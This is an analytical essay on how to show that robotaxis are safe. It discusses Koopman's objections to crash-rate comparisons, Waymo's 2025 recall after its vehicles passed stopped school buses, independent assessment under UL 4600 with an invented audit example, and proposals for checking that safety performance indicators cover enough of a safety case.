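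Koopman had set out his objections to evidence of this type seven months earlier, when a member of a system safety mailing list asked about an old paper on how many miles it takes to demonstrate safety. Koopman (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate previous experience, as may every change in the environment. He added that the human baseline varies greatly and is hard to determine, and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one, for instance by counting only crashes that were more than half their own fault. His last objection was that safety involves more than average failure rates, because of what he calls risk hot spots.

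The insurance institute's study addresses some of these concerns. The researchers had no robotaxi business to promote, matched areas and years, and counted crashes regardless of fault. But matching by area and year doesn't by itself account for all the differences Koopman lists elsewhere, such as the age of the cars, bad weather, and the presence of very young or drunk drivers in the human average. Most police-reportable crashes are also not fatal. When Koopman wrote *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he judged that no company yet had enough miles for a credible conclusion about deaths.

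His objection about updates is sound, though he could take it too far. An update may invalidate the evidence from past miles, but most updates change only part of the software. If a fleet has stayed well below the human crash rate through dozens of releases, that is some evidence that its developer manages releases well, though it doesn't show that the newest release is safe.

In the same essay, Koopman illustrates the problem of hot spots by imagining that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts that anyone would accept this outcome, even though the total is far lower. He says he doesn't expect it to happen, but uses it to show that an average can improve while one group bears a new and concentrated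 risk.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, had already collected less extreme cases from real streets. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency responders recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. Eleven of the 74 took place around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Nobody definitively showed that any of the recorded cases had hurt anyone. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine without hitting anything does not raise its crash rate.

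Koopman therefore proposes a list of minimum requirements instead of a single score. They include being no worse than comparable human drivers on average, shifting no substantial extra risk onto an identifiable group, and obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to. Missing any one requirement makes the vehicle unacceptable, so a developer can't use an excellent crash rate to excuse running red lights.

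Koopman treats a good crash rate as necessary but not sufficient. His requirements also fit into a safety case, since each can become a claim with its own threshold and measurements. A defender of crash rates could object that minimum requirements might keep off the road a vehicle that would have saved lives. Koopman accepts the principle behind this objection, and once a vehicle meets all the requirements, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

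### Waymo and the school buses

American law generally requires drivers to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo explained the failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December.

The software had long included features to keep the vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. Together, the new prediction method and the older features caused the software to sometimes treat a vehicle that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and to drive it on to clear the way. According to Waymo, this danger had not appeared before.

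Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document lists no crashes or injuries, and records that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before the August release. Those miles might have shown that earlier versions were safe, but if Waymo's account is right, they did not include this behaviour. NHTSA was less sure that the problem was so recent, and thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

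Waymo's chronology lists 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October, while analysing "increased rates" of vehicles passing buses whose stop arms were extended. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided on an urgent fix, which the company installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the matter and figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall.

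The violations continued after the fix. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about 19 incidents, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates. Some of those five may have involved vehicles still waiting for the new software, but that can't explain the later ones. By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

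At least one of these had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

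A simple count of buses passed would group this incident with the September ones, though they undermine different claims. In September the software misjudged whether it should move, while in January it was suitably cautious but the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. If the safety case had separate claims about the software's judgment and the remote assistant's answers, each with its own indicator, the engineers would have seen which claim each incident undermined.

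On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to the regulator, most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the repair (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That would be an improvement, although a vehicle can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

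The crash totals did not reveal any of this, and could hardly have done so. The August release was on most of the fleet for about seven weeks, or some 14 million miles, before the fix began. At a rate 68 per cent below the 4.1 crashes per million miles that ULSE gives for conventional vehicles, Waymo would expect about 18 crashes over that distance, give or take four or five, so the total would have looked normal even if a vehicle had hit a child beside a bus.

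A count of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would have reacted much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety case allowed one violation in 10,000 encounters and that the fleet met 20,000 stopped buses in those weeks. At that rate, the developer would expect two violations, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in 700,000.

No public record shows whether Waymo had such an indicator. The phrase "increased rates" means that by October the company was counting these events and comparing the count with something. But the recall report mentions neither a threshold nor a claim in a safety case, so the count may have been a safety performance indicator, a KPI or an analysis that began after the first complaints.

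NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, required Waymo to describe the metrics and criteria it used in any safety assessment related to the incidents, and to explain how it monitors whether its vehicles obey the signals on buses. NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

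A defender of crash rates can still find support in this case. Waymo stressed that the vehicles' sensors and collision avoidance kept working as they passed the buses, and no child was hurt. Human drivers also pass school buses, as five apparently did in Austin on 12 January. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed in December 2025 that its updated software already did better than people in these situations. If so, the fleet might have been making these streets safer even while it broke the law.

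But anyone making this reply needs a violation rate for both Waymo and human drivers, and so already accepts that crash totals aren't enough. The reply also relies on a small number of encounters in which children happened not to be in the way. Koopman counts passing a stopped school bus as a safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, and the regulator evidently agreed, since it opened an investigation with no crashes on record.

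### What would settle the dispute

The factual part of the disagreement is whether indicators tied to claims warn of harm earlier or better than past crash rates do. A company could test this by fixing its thresholds before each software release, publishing the indicator results from the first few weeks, and then publishing crashes and injuries for the following year. If releases with violations later caused more harm than releases without them, and past crash rates predicted this less well, the indicators would be worth using. If violations didn't predict harm, the money would be better spent on faster and more uniform crash reporting, which Teoh and colleagues also want.

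Such a test is difficult because a responsible company fixes the problem as soon as an indicator fails, so the crashes that would have validated the indicator never happen. Researchers would have to rely on data from the weeks between a violation and its repair, or on near misses serious enough to stand in for crashes. They would probably need to pool several companies' data, since no single fleet has enough severe crashes per release.

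The school-bus case needs much less information. Waymo's list of indicators as it stood before 20 August 2025, with thresholds and dates, would be enough. If an indicator for stopped buses failed in September, the scheme worked as a warning, and the company took more than a month to decide on a fix. If the indicator existed and never failed, its threshold was too lenient. If there was no such indicator, neither the crash totals nor the safety case captured the problem, and the regulator learned of it from news reports.

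Data cannot settle whether a robotaxi that drives past a school bus's stop arm and hits nobody has acted unsafely or only illegally. Koopman will still conclude that the fleet failed a requirement, although people who count only injuries will consider its record excellent.

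## How assessors check the indicators against the safety case

Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had an indicator for stopped school buses. At a company that follows UL 4600, the development team and someone independent of the team should both be able to answer that kind of question, because each reviews the safety case. The standard calls the team's own review self-assessment. According to ULSE, a company needs both reviews to validate its conformance.

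### Two reviews of the same safety case

In a self-assessment, engineers who know the vehicle judge the technical substance of the safety case. For an indicator, they ask whether the metric measures the right thing and whether the threshold is strict enough.

The independent assessor's job was originally narrower. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which dates from the time of the first edition, describes it as mainly an audit of completeness and traceability. A safety case is complete if it addresses everything the standard calls for, or argues why a point doesn't apply. It is traceable if a reader can follow recorded links from a claim to its indicators and evidence, and back.

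In 2020 Mobility Engineering reported that a company establishes conformance through a "self-audit" and an "independent assessment". These names almost reversed the jobs as Koopman described them, in which the team assessed and the independent reviewer audited. The second edition changed "self-audit" to "self-assessment", as UL notes in its list of revisions.

Koopman explains in *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* that under the second edition, the independent assessor now examines both the form and the technical substance of the safety case to make sure it is acceptable. He calls this compatible with the earlier approach. None of the changes UL lists for the third edition affect assessment, so this wider role presumably still applies.

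UL 4600 therefore now calls for more than a traceability audit from the assessor. The audit is still worth understanding because it remains part of the job, and because a company that claims conformance with the first edition may have had little else from its independent assessor.

The second edition also distinguished "independent" assessors from "external" ones. An independent assessor is separate from the development team but may work for the same company, while an external assessor comes from outside the company. The company chooses which to use, though Koopman encourages using an external one.

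In other industries, the second reviewer usually has more authority. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing assurance cases (the broader category that includes safety cases), describes the normal process, in which the developer prepares and reviews its own case and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Under UL 4600, an independent assessor takes the authority's place, but the assessor's approval doesn't license anything.

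### What counts as a failure to conform

Chapter 17, the last chapter, covers assessment, but an assessor checks the safety case against requirements from all the chapters on its content. Each clause is a "shall" statement that a company must meet to conform. Prompt elements are more flexible, and for each one the assessor looks for either a passage that addresses it or a reason for leaving it out. Providing neither is the clearest failure. A weak reason is harder to mark down because someone has to judge how weak it is.

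According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the voting draft of UL 4600, clause 8.4.1 covers the claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well. The developer must support this claim with at least two figures, the rate at which the software misses real objects and the rate at which it reports objects that aren't there, and may add other relevant metrics. An assessor without specialist knowledge can confirm in a few minutes that both rates are present, but judging whether they are good enough requires knowing how the rest of the vehicle handles a missed object.

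The same goes for most of the requirements on indicators. The assessor can look up whether the indicators appear in the safety case itself, whether some are leading, whether each has a threshold and a claim, and whether the company stores the data with the software version that produced them.

A company can conform to UL 4600 despite SPI violations. The standard assumes that some claims will turn out to be false, and it requires the company to notice and respond. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for a mining safety group, describe the expected response as finding and fixing the root cause of each alert, which may lie in testing, operating procedures or the data used to train the software. A company that had ten violations last year could conform if it recorded what it did about each one. Reporting no violations might not be enough if the company never collected the data.

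An assessor also has to interpret long periods in which no indicator crosses its threshold. Herd and Heinemann point out that sustained good performance gets only indirect credit, through periodic reviews or expert assessments. Reviewers need to know whether the indicators stayed within their thresholds because the vehicle was safe or because the thresholds were too loose.

### An invented audit

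This example, including its figures, is invented. A robotaxi company operates in one city at up to 40 kilometres per hour. Its safety case contains six claims, all marked safety-critical, and the company says it has five indicators. The example contains four deliberate faults, and everything not shown in the table is in order.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold for a violation | Software version stored with the data? |
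|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet hits a pedestrian no more than once per 10 million km on average | Collisions with pedestrians | 4 or more in 10 million km | Yes |
| The vehicle detects pedestrians in its path in time to brake | Late or missed detections | More than 1 in 100 pedestrians | Yes |
| The vehicle passes pedestrians at a safe distance | Passes closer than 1 metre | None | Yes |
| The vehicle stops within 20 metres on a wet road | None | None | Not applicable |
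| If the main computer fails, the backup stops the vehicle safely | Share of backup stops that succeed | Below 99% | No |
| Technicians recalibrate the sensors correctly after repairs | Errors found on re-inspection | More than 2 per 1,000 repairs | Yes |

The auditor starts with the claims and looks for the indicator attached to each. Five claims have one, but the claim about wet roads has only a track test, which the company ran on new tyres. The safety case doesn't explain why the company thought the test was enough.

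The auditor's finding is that the company has not explained why the claim has no indicator. Since Ratiu and colleagues list no rule that every claim must have one, the company can either start logging stopping distances in the rain or argue that a track test and weekly tyre inspections make an indicator unnecessary. The auditor can confirm that the company has given a reason, but an engineer has to judge whether it is a good one.

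Next the auditor traces each indicator back to its claim. The count of close passes is plotted on a weekly chart with no threshold, so no count, however high, would show that the claim about safe distance is false. By Koopman's definition, that makes the count a key performance indicator. That leaves the company with four safety performance indicators, and two safety-critical claims without one.

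An auditor who starts from the claim about safe distance can easily miss this fault, because they find a measurement attached to the claim and move on. An auditor using the first edition, which has a looser definition, might have accepted the chart anyway.

The indicator for the backup computer has a threshold and a claim. The log shows that 991 of 1,000 backup stops succeeded, and this rate of 99.1 per cent just meets the threshold. But the fleet ran two software versions during that time, and the log doesn't record which version each vehicle had, although the note at 9.1.4.6.3 requires that link. An auditor can find this gap without assessing the backup computer itself, because the version column is empty. As with the pooled figures for hard braking, the total could hide a worse new version. For example, the new version might have succeeded in 193 of 200 stops, compared with 798 of 800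 for the old one.

The indicator for late detections passes all of these checks. It has a claim, a threshold and a software version. The latest result is 1 late detection in 400 pedestrians, below the limit of 1 in 100. An auditor who checks only the links would find no problem with this indicator.

An engineer would want to know how many collisions the limit allows. Suppose that in 10 million kilometres the fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians in its path, and that the company assumes in its analysis that 1 late detection in 100 ends in a collision. At the limit, the fleet would detect 1,000 pedestrians late and hit 10 of them, whereas the safety case allows only one collision over that distance.

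Even the current rate of 1 in 400 is too high. It means 250 late detections and an average of 2.5 collisions per 10 million kilometres, so the claim about collisions is already false. The collision indicator will probably not show this soon. At that average, there is about a 76 per cent chance of seeing fewer than four collisions, in which case the company would record no violation.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 would use up the whole collision budget, and vehicles also hit pedestrians for other reasons, so the right limit is lower. But even 1 in 1,000 would have exposed the problem early, because in the first million kilometres the company would have counted about 25 late detections where the limit allowed 10.

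A more thorough paper check might have caught the lax threshold. Koopman and Widen mention a highly recommended prompt element, 6.1.1.3.a, on adding up the risks of the whole item. If the company had done this, its safety case would show how many collisions it expects from each cause, and an auditor could compare the figures and see that 10 is more than one.

However, the calculation depends on its assumptions. If the company had assumed that 1 late detection in 1,000 ends in a collision, the same limit would imply one collision, and the figures would appear to fit. To challenge that assumption, the assessor would have to know something about how often pedestrians jump clear and how hard the vehicle can brake at the last moment.

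### Why the work was divided this way

Auditing links has the advantage that different auditors should get the same answer, since each will find the empty column and the missing threshold. Two engineers discussing the limit for late detections may reasonably disagree about how often a late detection ends in a crash.

UL 4600 was intended to produce this kind of consistency. Fratrik and Nneji, who presented the standard for Edge Case Research, list "consistency in safety assessment" among the things it helps ensure, and *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the draft as offering guidance through "repeatable assessment of safety cases". Both sources describe a goal, and someone could test whether the standard meets it by giving the same safety case to several assessors and comparing their findings.

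The division also suits a technology-neutral standard. An auditor can check that each indicator has a claim and a threshold, whether the vehicle uses lidar or only cameras. If the standard specified how strict the thresholds must be, it would need separate figures for each design, and those figures would quickly become outdated.

Trade secrets are a further reason, since a competitor could learn a lot from a company's rate of late detections. Koopman's FAQ says developers need not reveal technical information from the safety case to the public, or to any third party unless they wish to. Because the independent assessor can be an employee, a company can conform without showing its safety case to anyone outside.

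*LLMs as Judges* describes manual review as slow and labour-intensive and calls for at least partial automation. Checking links is the obvious part to automate, since a script could search nightly for claims without indicators and data without a software version. In a post published the day before *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, Koopman also recommends that companies run mock conformance checks near the end of validation, and he treats each problem found as a bug report against the safety case.

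These are good reasons to have a traceability audit, but they don't justify leaving the thresholds entirely to the development team. In the invented case, the fault that was missed is the one most directly connected to people being hit. The engineers reviewing the limit for late detections may have chosen it themselves and may share the assumption that made it look reasonable. They may also have a launch date to meet, and a stricter limit would mean more violations to investigate.

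The second edition partly addresses this problem by asking the independent assessor to look at substance too. A competent assessor should then notice that the limit for late detections allows ten times as many collisions as the safety case does. The company would have to tighten the limit or explain the discrepancy.

The company could also rewrite the claim. If the safety case allowed ten collisions per 10 million kilometres, the limit of 1 in 100 would match it, at least until the company added the other causes of collisions. As Koopman and Widen explain, UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the case decides what the word means. The assessor might think ten is far too many but would find no figure in the standard to support the objection.

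The standard's definition of a safety case calls for a compelling argument, so an assessor in that position could still refuse to sign on the ground that this one isn't compelling. But another assessor might find it compelling enough, and the audit would lose the consistency that made it attractive. Assessors using UL 4600 will struggle to question the thresholds and still nearly always agree unless someone supplies figures for acceptable risk. Even then, sound thresholds would not show that the indicators as a whole cover enough of the safety case.

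### What outsiders learn from a claim of conformance

The process ends with an assessment report. According to Koopman's FAQ, a report on the whole system covers how far the company has met the standard's requirements, but not the contents of the safety case.

If the invented company repaired the three faults that the auditor found, its report could show full conformance. The report would still omit three figures from the safety case that would let a reader do the multiplication: the limit for late detections (1 in 100), the latest result (1 in 400) and the company's collision budget (one per 10 million kilometres).

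Some matters lie outside the standard, so even a perfect score is little evidence about them. The developer must identify what people contribute to safety, such as inspecting the vehicle, but UL's scope text leaves out the specifics of ensuring that they do it well. In January 2026, a remote assistant gave a Waymo vehicle in Austin a wrong answer, a failure close to the edge of what the standard covers. A safety case could record that the vehicle relies on such answers, and an assessor could confirm this, without either establishing how often the answers are right.

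Most people will never see the assessor's report. UL 4600 conformance doesn't come with a certificate, and a company may choose not to announce it. When the independent assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Anyone can read the standard online for free, but an outsider can't tell whether a company has followed it.

The public usually sees a conformance claim only as a sentence on a website or in a brochure. In a post about conformance to safety standards in general, Koopman explains how little such a sentence can mean. The weakest version says that a product follows a standard "in the spirit of" the text. Nobody can check that claim because it doesn't commit the company to meeting any particular clause.

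A company may also say that it uses an internal standard it considers equivalent, or that its engineers believe they conform. An in-house review team gives somewhat better assurance, but less if it reports to the engineering manager, who may want it to find that the product conforms. Koopman puts more trust in a group that is properly separated from development, and most in a qualified external assessor with a record of integrity. He accepts that any of these may suit some product, but he wants as much independence as possible for systems on which lives depend.

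A company's claim of conformance can be true but cover very little of its product. Koopman finds it fairly common for companies to announce conformance when they have checked only the hardware, even though software performs much of the safety-critical work. Others include software, but only the part that tests the hardware. The assessor may have looked at only three or four of a product's dozens of safety-critical functions. For a self-driving car, Koopman would also ask about the cloud services and the system that collects training data.

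If the invented company claimed conformance for its driving software alone, its claim would leave out the technicians who recalibrate the sensors and the indicator that counts their mistakes. The claim would cover much less than the item that UL 4600 assesses.

Koopman's other concern is tailoring, which means leaving out clauses that don't apply. Many standards allow it, and it saves pointless work. But companies under budget and deadline pressure may also leave out clauses that do matter, and some treat everything that isn't strictly required as optional. UL 4600 only highly recommends adding up the total risk and comparing leading metrics with lagging ones, so tailoring could remove the checks most likely to expose a lax threshold.

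He doesn't object to partial conformance as long as the company is "crystal clear" about what it is claiming. During development, the share of requirements met so far is a useful measure of progress, and a finished product can leave out what has no bearing on safety. For UL 4600, the company could name the edition, describe the item, list the highly recommended points it skipped, and say who assessed the case and whom that person reports to. This would fit on one page and would not require the company to publish any thresholds.

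## Whether anyone can show that the indicators cover enough

Even if a company publishes such a page, ties every indicator to a claim and chooses sensible thresholds, its indicators might still miss many of the ways its safety case could fail. Ratiu and colleagues, three of whom worked for Volkswagen companies when they wrote their paper, call safety performance indicators a promising approach whose limits nobody has studied well. Among other questions, they ask whether a chosen set of indicators covers enough of the safety case.

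### The argument behind the indicators

UL 4600 requires indicators, but the reasons they should keep a safety case valid are often left implicit. Ratiu and colleagues write out this reasoning as a separate safety argument. Its main claim is that the company has made the indicators part of its safety management system and uses them to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. For this to be true, the company must not only define its indicators well but also collect and analyse violations in time and respond adequately.

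Defining the indicators well includes covering enough of the safety case, which Ratiu and colleagues divide into three requirements:

- Lagging indicators must capture every failure at the level of the whole vehicle, including each incident, loss and near miss.
- Leading indicators must predict losses early enough for the company to act.
- All important aspects of the safety case must have enough indicators. Ratiu and colleagues take six of these aspects from UL 4600 and leave the list open for additions from company standards or other literature.

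An assessor could check the lagging indicators fairly easily by listing the kinds of loss and looking for an indicator that counts each one. The leading indicators are harder, because whether a warning comes early enough depends on accidents that haven't happened yet. Someone also has to judge which aspects of the safety case are important and how many indicators are enough for each.

### How a claim can fail while its indicator looks healthy

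The traffic-cone monitor can miss a false claim because it ignores distant cones, but its threshold is a bigger weakness. Herd and Heinemann counted a camera frame as a violation only if the model missed at least half of the cones within range. A model that missed four out of ten of these cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though it would find only 60 per cent of them, compared with 95.66 per cent in the tests before deployment.

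Herd and Heinemann's method treats each window of ten frames without a violation as a little more evidence that the claim is true, and raises the claim's confidence score. It cuts the score at once when a violation occurs. This is reasonable, but the strength of the evidence from violation-free windows depends on how well the threshold is set. Herd and Heinemann accept that real thresholds may need extensive tuning.

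Sometimes the developer can't measure what the claim is about. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, give the example of the probability of missing a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The engineers who know the detection software may therefore propose a substitute measure, such as how much several versions of the neural network disagree. They may also track conditions that affect perception, such as weather, time of day and speed.

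Like redundant sensors, the networks may share a weakness. If few of their training images showed people in wheelchairs, they may all miss a wheelchair user and show no disagreement.

Ratiu and colleagues think that a company can monitor only a subset of its claims, so many claims will also have no indicator. In a safety case with 2,000 claims and 200 indicators, for example, 1,600 claims have none even if each indicator serves two claims. If one of those 1,600 fails, an indicator on a broader claim may still register the failure, as the collision rate eventually would with worn tyres, but by then the fleet is closer to a loss.

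### The objections

Ratiu and colleagues then list eleven "challenge claims" (CC1 to CC11), each of which would undermine part of their own argument if it were true. They present these as possibilities to look for, not as findings.

CC1 is the broadest. It is the claim that the system is so complex, and the world around it so open and changeable, that no set of indicators can detect enough of the safety case's failures. A developer can't refute this with a long list of indicators, because the next failure may be of a kind that nobody thought of. But a safety case allows for some risk, so the indicators only have to catch enough failures to keep the risk at the accepted level. Whether they do will differ from fleet to fleet.

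CC2 to CC4 each challenge one of the coverage requirements. According to CC2, claims about the whole vehicle may fail unacceptably often without causing a violation. If a company had claimed that its robotaxis don't endanger the public and counted only collisions, it would have missed the San Francisco cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. According to CC3, nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading indicators predict well enough. UL 4600 recommends comparing their predictions with lagging results, but this helps only once there are results to compare. According to CC4, a large safety case will have branches without enough indicators.

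Even an accurate leading indicator may not give the company enough time to respond (CC5), and the response may come too late or fail to work (CC9). Waymo took 53 days from the first school-bus citation to finish installing its fix, and its fleet would have driven about 15 million miles in that time. A warning a week before the first injury would therefore be too late for a software fix like this one, though the company could still restrict where or when its vehicles drive. A company with a larger fleet has less time to respond, because the same risk per mile leads to a loss sooner.

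### Indicators about the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues respond to these challenges with what they call meta-SPIs, which monitor whether the other indicators are working. The first tracks system-level losses that occur while no lower-level indicator shows a violation, and the second tracks violations of higher-level claims under the same condition.

The invented figures below show how the two would work for a robotaxi fleet. The broadest claim comes first, and the last three support the claim about distance.

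| Claim | What counts as a violation | March | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet hits at most one pedestrian per 10 million km | 4 or more collisions in 10 million km | 0 | 1 |
| The vehicle stays at least 1 metre from pedestrians | More than 5 closer passes per 100,000 km | 9 | 3 |
| The vehicle detects pedestrians in time | More than 1 late detection in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,400 |
| The vehicle stops within 20 metres | More than 1 longer stop in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,100 |
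| The vehicle predicts when pedestrians will step into the road | No indicator | – | – |

In March the vehicles pass too close to pedestrians nine times per 100,000 kilometres, which is a violation, while the indicators for detection and stopping stay well within their limits. The second meta-SPI shows the mismatch. Engineers watch the recordings and find that the vehicles detected the pedestrians but expected them to wait at the kerb. The claim about prediction has no indicator, so the company adds one before anyone has been hurt.

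In July a vehicle hits someone who runs out from between two parked vans. Every lower-level indicator is within its threshold, so the first meta-SPI counts the collision as a loss without warning. The investigators find that the safety case contains no claim about people hidden by parked vehicles. An audit of links could not have found this gap, because there was no claim to link an indicator to.

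Meta-SPIs therefore find gaps after something has gone wrong, though not necessarily after an injury. They can find gaps earlier when more levels of the safety case have indicators. If the company had monitored only collisions, detection and stopping, it would not have noticed the March problem until a vehicle hit someone.

The first meta-SPI also needs more precise wording. The example safety case allows one collision per 10 million kilometres, so one loss without warning doesn't prove that coverage is poor. Ratiu and colleagues don't say how many such losses would.

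In a large safety case the opposite error is more likely. As Ratiu and colleagues word it, the first meta-SPI reports a loss only if no lower-level indicator shows a violation. With 200 indicators like those in the earlier example, unrelated false alarms would stop it from reporting about nine in ten losses that came without warning. The company could avoid most of these omissions by considering only indicators in the same branch of the argument as the loss. With ten indicators in the branch, the chance of such a false alarm falls to about 11 per cent.

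Rare losses are a harder problem. A fleet the size of Waymo's in 2025, with one serious loss per 100 million kilometres, would take about six years to have ten losses, and those ten would give only a rough idea of how many come without warning. Until then, if a meta-SPI has reported nothing, coverage may be good or may not have been tested yet, a weakness meta-SPIs share with the indicators they monitor.

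They are more useful for checking how a company responds. One detects violations that recur before the company has finished analysing the earlier ones, a sign that the safety team can't keep up. Another detects when a response fails to prevent further violations of the same indicator. If Waymo had an indicator for its school-bus violations, a monitor of this kind could have given the company a documented reason to try a different remedy or restrict operation when the violations continued after the fix.

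Ratiu and colleagues did not test the meta-SPIs they proposed and left validation to future work. Their funding came partly from AutoDevSafeOps, a German research project on updating car software safely, which ended in September 2025. The project's final report, *MANNHEIM* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), lists the 2024 paper among its publications but no later one with meta-SPIs in its title. Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes how one partner used synthetic field data to monitor ordinary safety performance indicators for a construction-zone function.

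### Starting from a risk model

A company could choose its indicators by a method that leaves fewer gaps, rather than wait for gaps to appear. Denney and Pai (2024), of NASA's Ames Research Center, propose one such method in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. They object that in existing approaches, a failed indicator suggests which part of an argument is wrong but not how much the risk has changed.

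Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. The accident to prevent is running off the side of the runway. They model it as a chain of events. For example, obscured markings lead the aircraft to stray from the centreline and then leave the runway. Barriers, such as emergency braking, sit between the events, and each has an estimated probability of working. They work backwards from an overall target for the accident to a target for each event and barrier, and each of these targets becomes the threshold of an indicator.

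One barrier disengages the neural network when it can no longer be trusted. In 32 flight tests it fails 8 times, so the starting estimate is that it works 75 per cent of the time. To be conservative, Denney and Pai ask for performance at least one standard deviation better, which is about 82.5 per cent, and settle on a limit of 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. (Strictly, 8 successes in 10 falls just short.)

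An assessor can test the threshold because its derivation is given. A barrier that works 75 per cent of the time has about a 47 per cent chance of failing three or more times in ten uses. The indicator would therefore report a violation in nearly half of all measurement periods, even if the barrier worked as well as it did in the tests. These numbers are illustrative, but with a real system an assessor could ask for a longer measurement period or more tests.

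In the next step of the example, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. The barrier then fails 4 times in 10, which is a violation. Adding these results to the flight tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71 per cent. Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the markings are obscured, from 5 to 6.7 per cent. The estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. This is 1.49 times the earlier risk, but it still counts as "low" in aviation's risk categories.

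If the operator then relaxes the emergency braking too, the estimate rises to 2.4 in 10,000, which is 15 times the original and above the target. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening of safeguards "practical drift". A count of accidents would not reveal it, because the estimate can exceed the target without any aircraft leaving the runway.

Denney and Pai also outline a formal check that the argument and the indicators match. One procedure extracts the indicators from a safety argument, and another builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. Extracting the indicators from that skeleton should return the original set. The full argument must also contain everything in a skeleton built from its own indicators, though it may contain more. They intend the check to ensure that every quantifiable part of the argument has an indicator.

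With such a model, an assessor could check where a threshold came from, how much a violation adds to the risk of an accident, and whether any event or barrier in the model lacks an indicator. UL 4600's links don't show any of these. In the invented audit, the assessor would easily find the lax limit for late detections, because the model would give the number of collisions that limit allows.

But the check covers only what is in the model. If the engineers left out a cause of accidents, it has no probability, barrier or indicator in the model, and the argument and the indicators can still match perfectly. Denney and Pai had only a preliminary version of the software, and they acknowledge legitimate doubts about using calculated probabilities for very rare events.

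### Starting from assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, shares these doubts and has others. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she gives the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The assumed rate of the dangerous event was one in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times as often. She also cites studies in which different groups analysed the same system and calculated very different frequencies.

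Leveson would therefore start from the assumptions the design depends on. For each one, the company asks whether it could plausibly fail during the system's life, rather than how likely it is to fail. If it could, the company either designs in protection against the failure or monitors the assumption. Every leading indicator comes with the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what the company will do if it no longer holds.

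Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and that every aircraft would carry a working transponder, since TCAS can't detect aircraft without one. They also assumed that pilots would follow TCAS even if an air traffic controller told them something different.

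In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The Swiss control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done this at night. One airline had long failed to train its pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, when its instructions conflicted with the controller's, and nobody had checked. A duty roster and a training record would have revealed both problems beforehand, without accident statistics or an estimate of probability.

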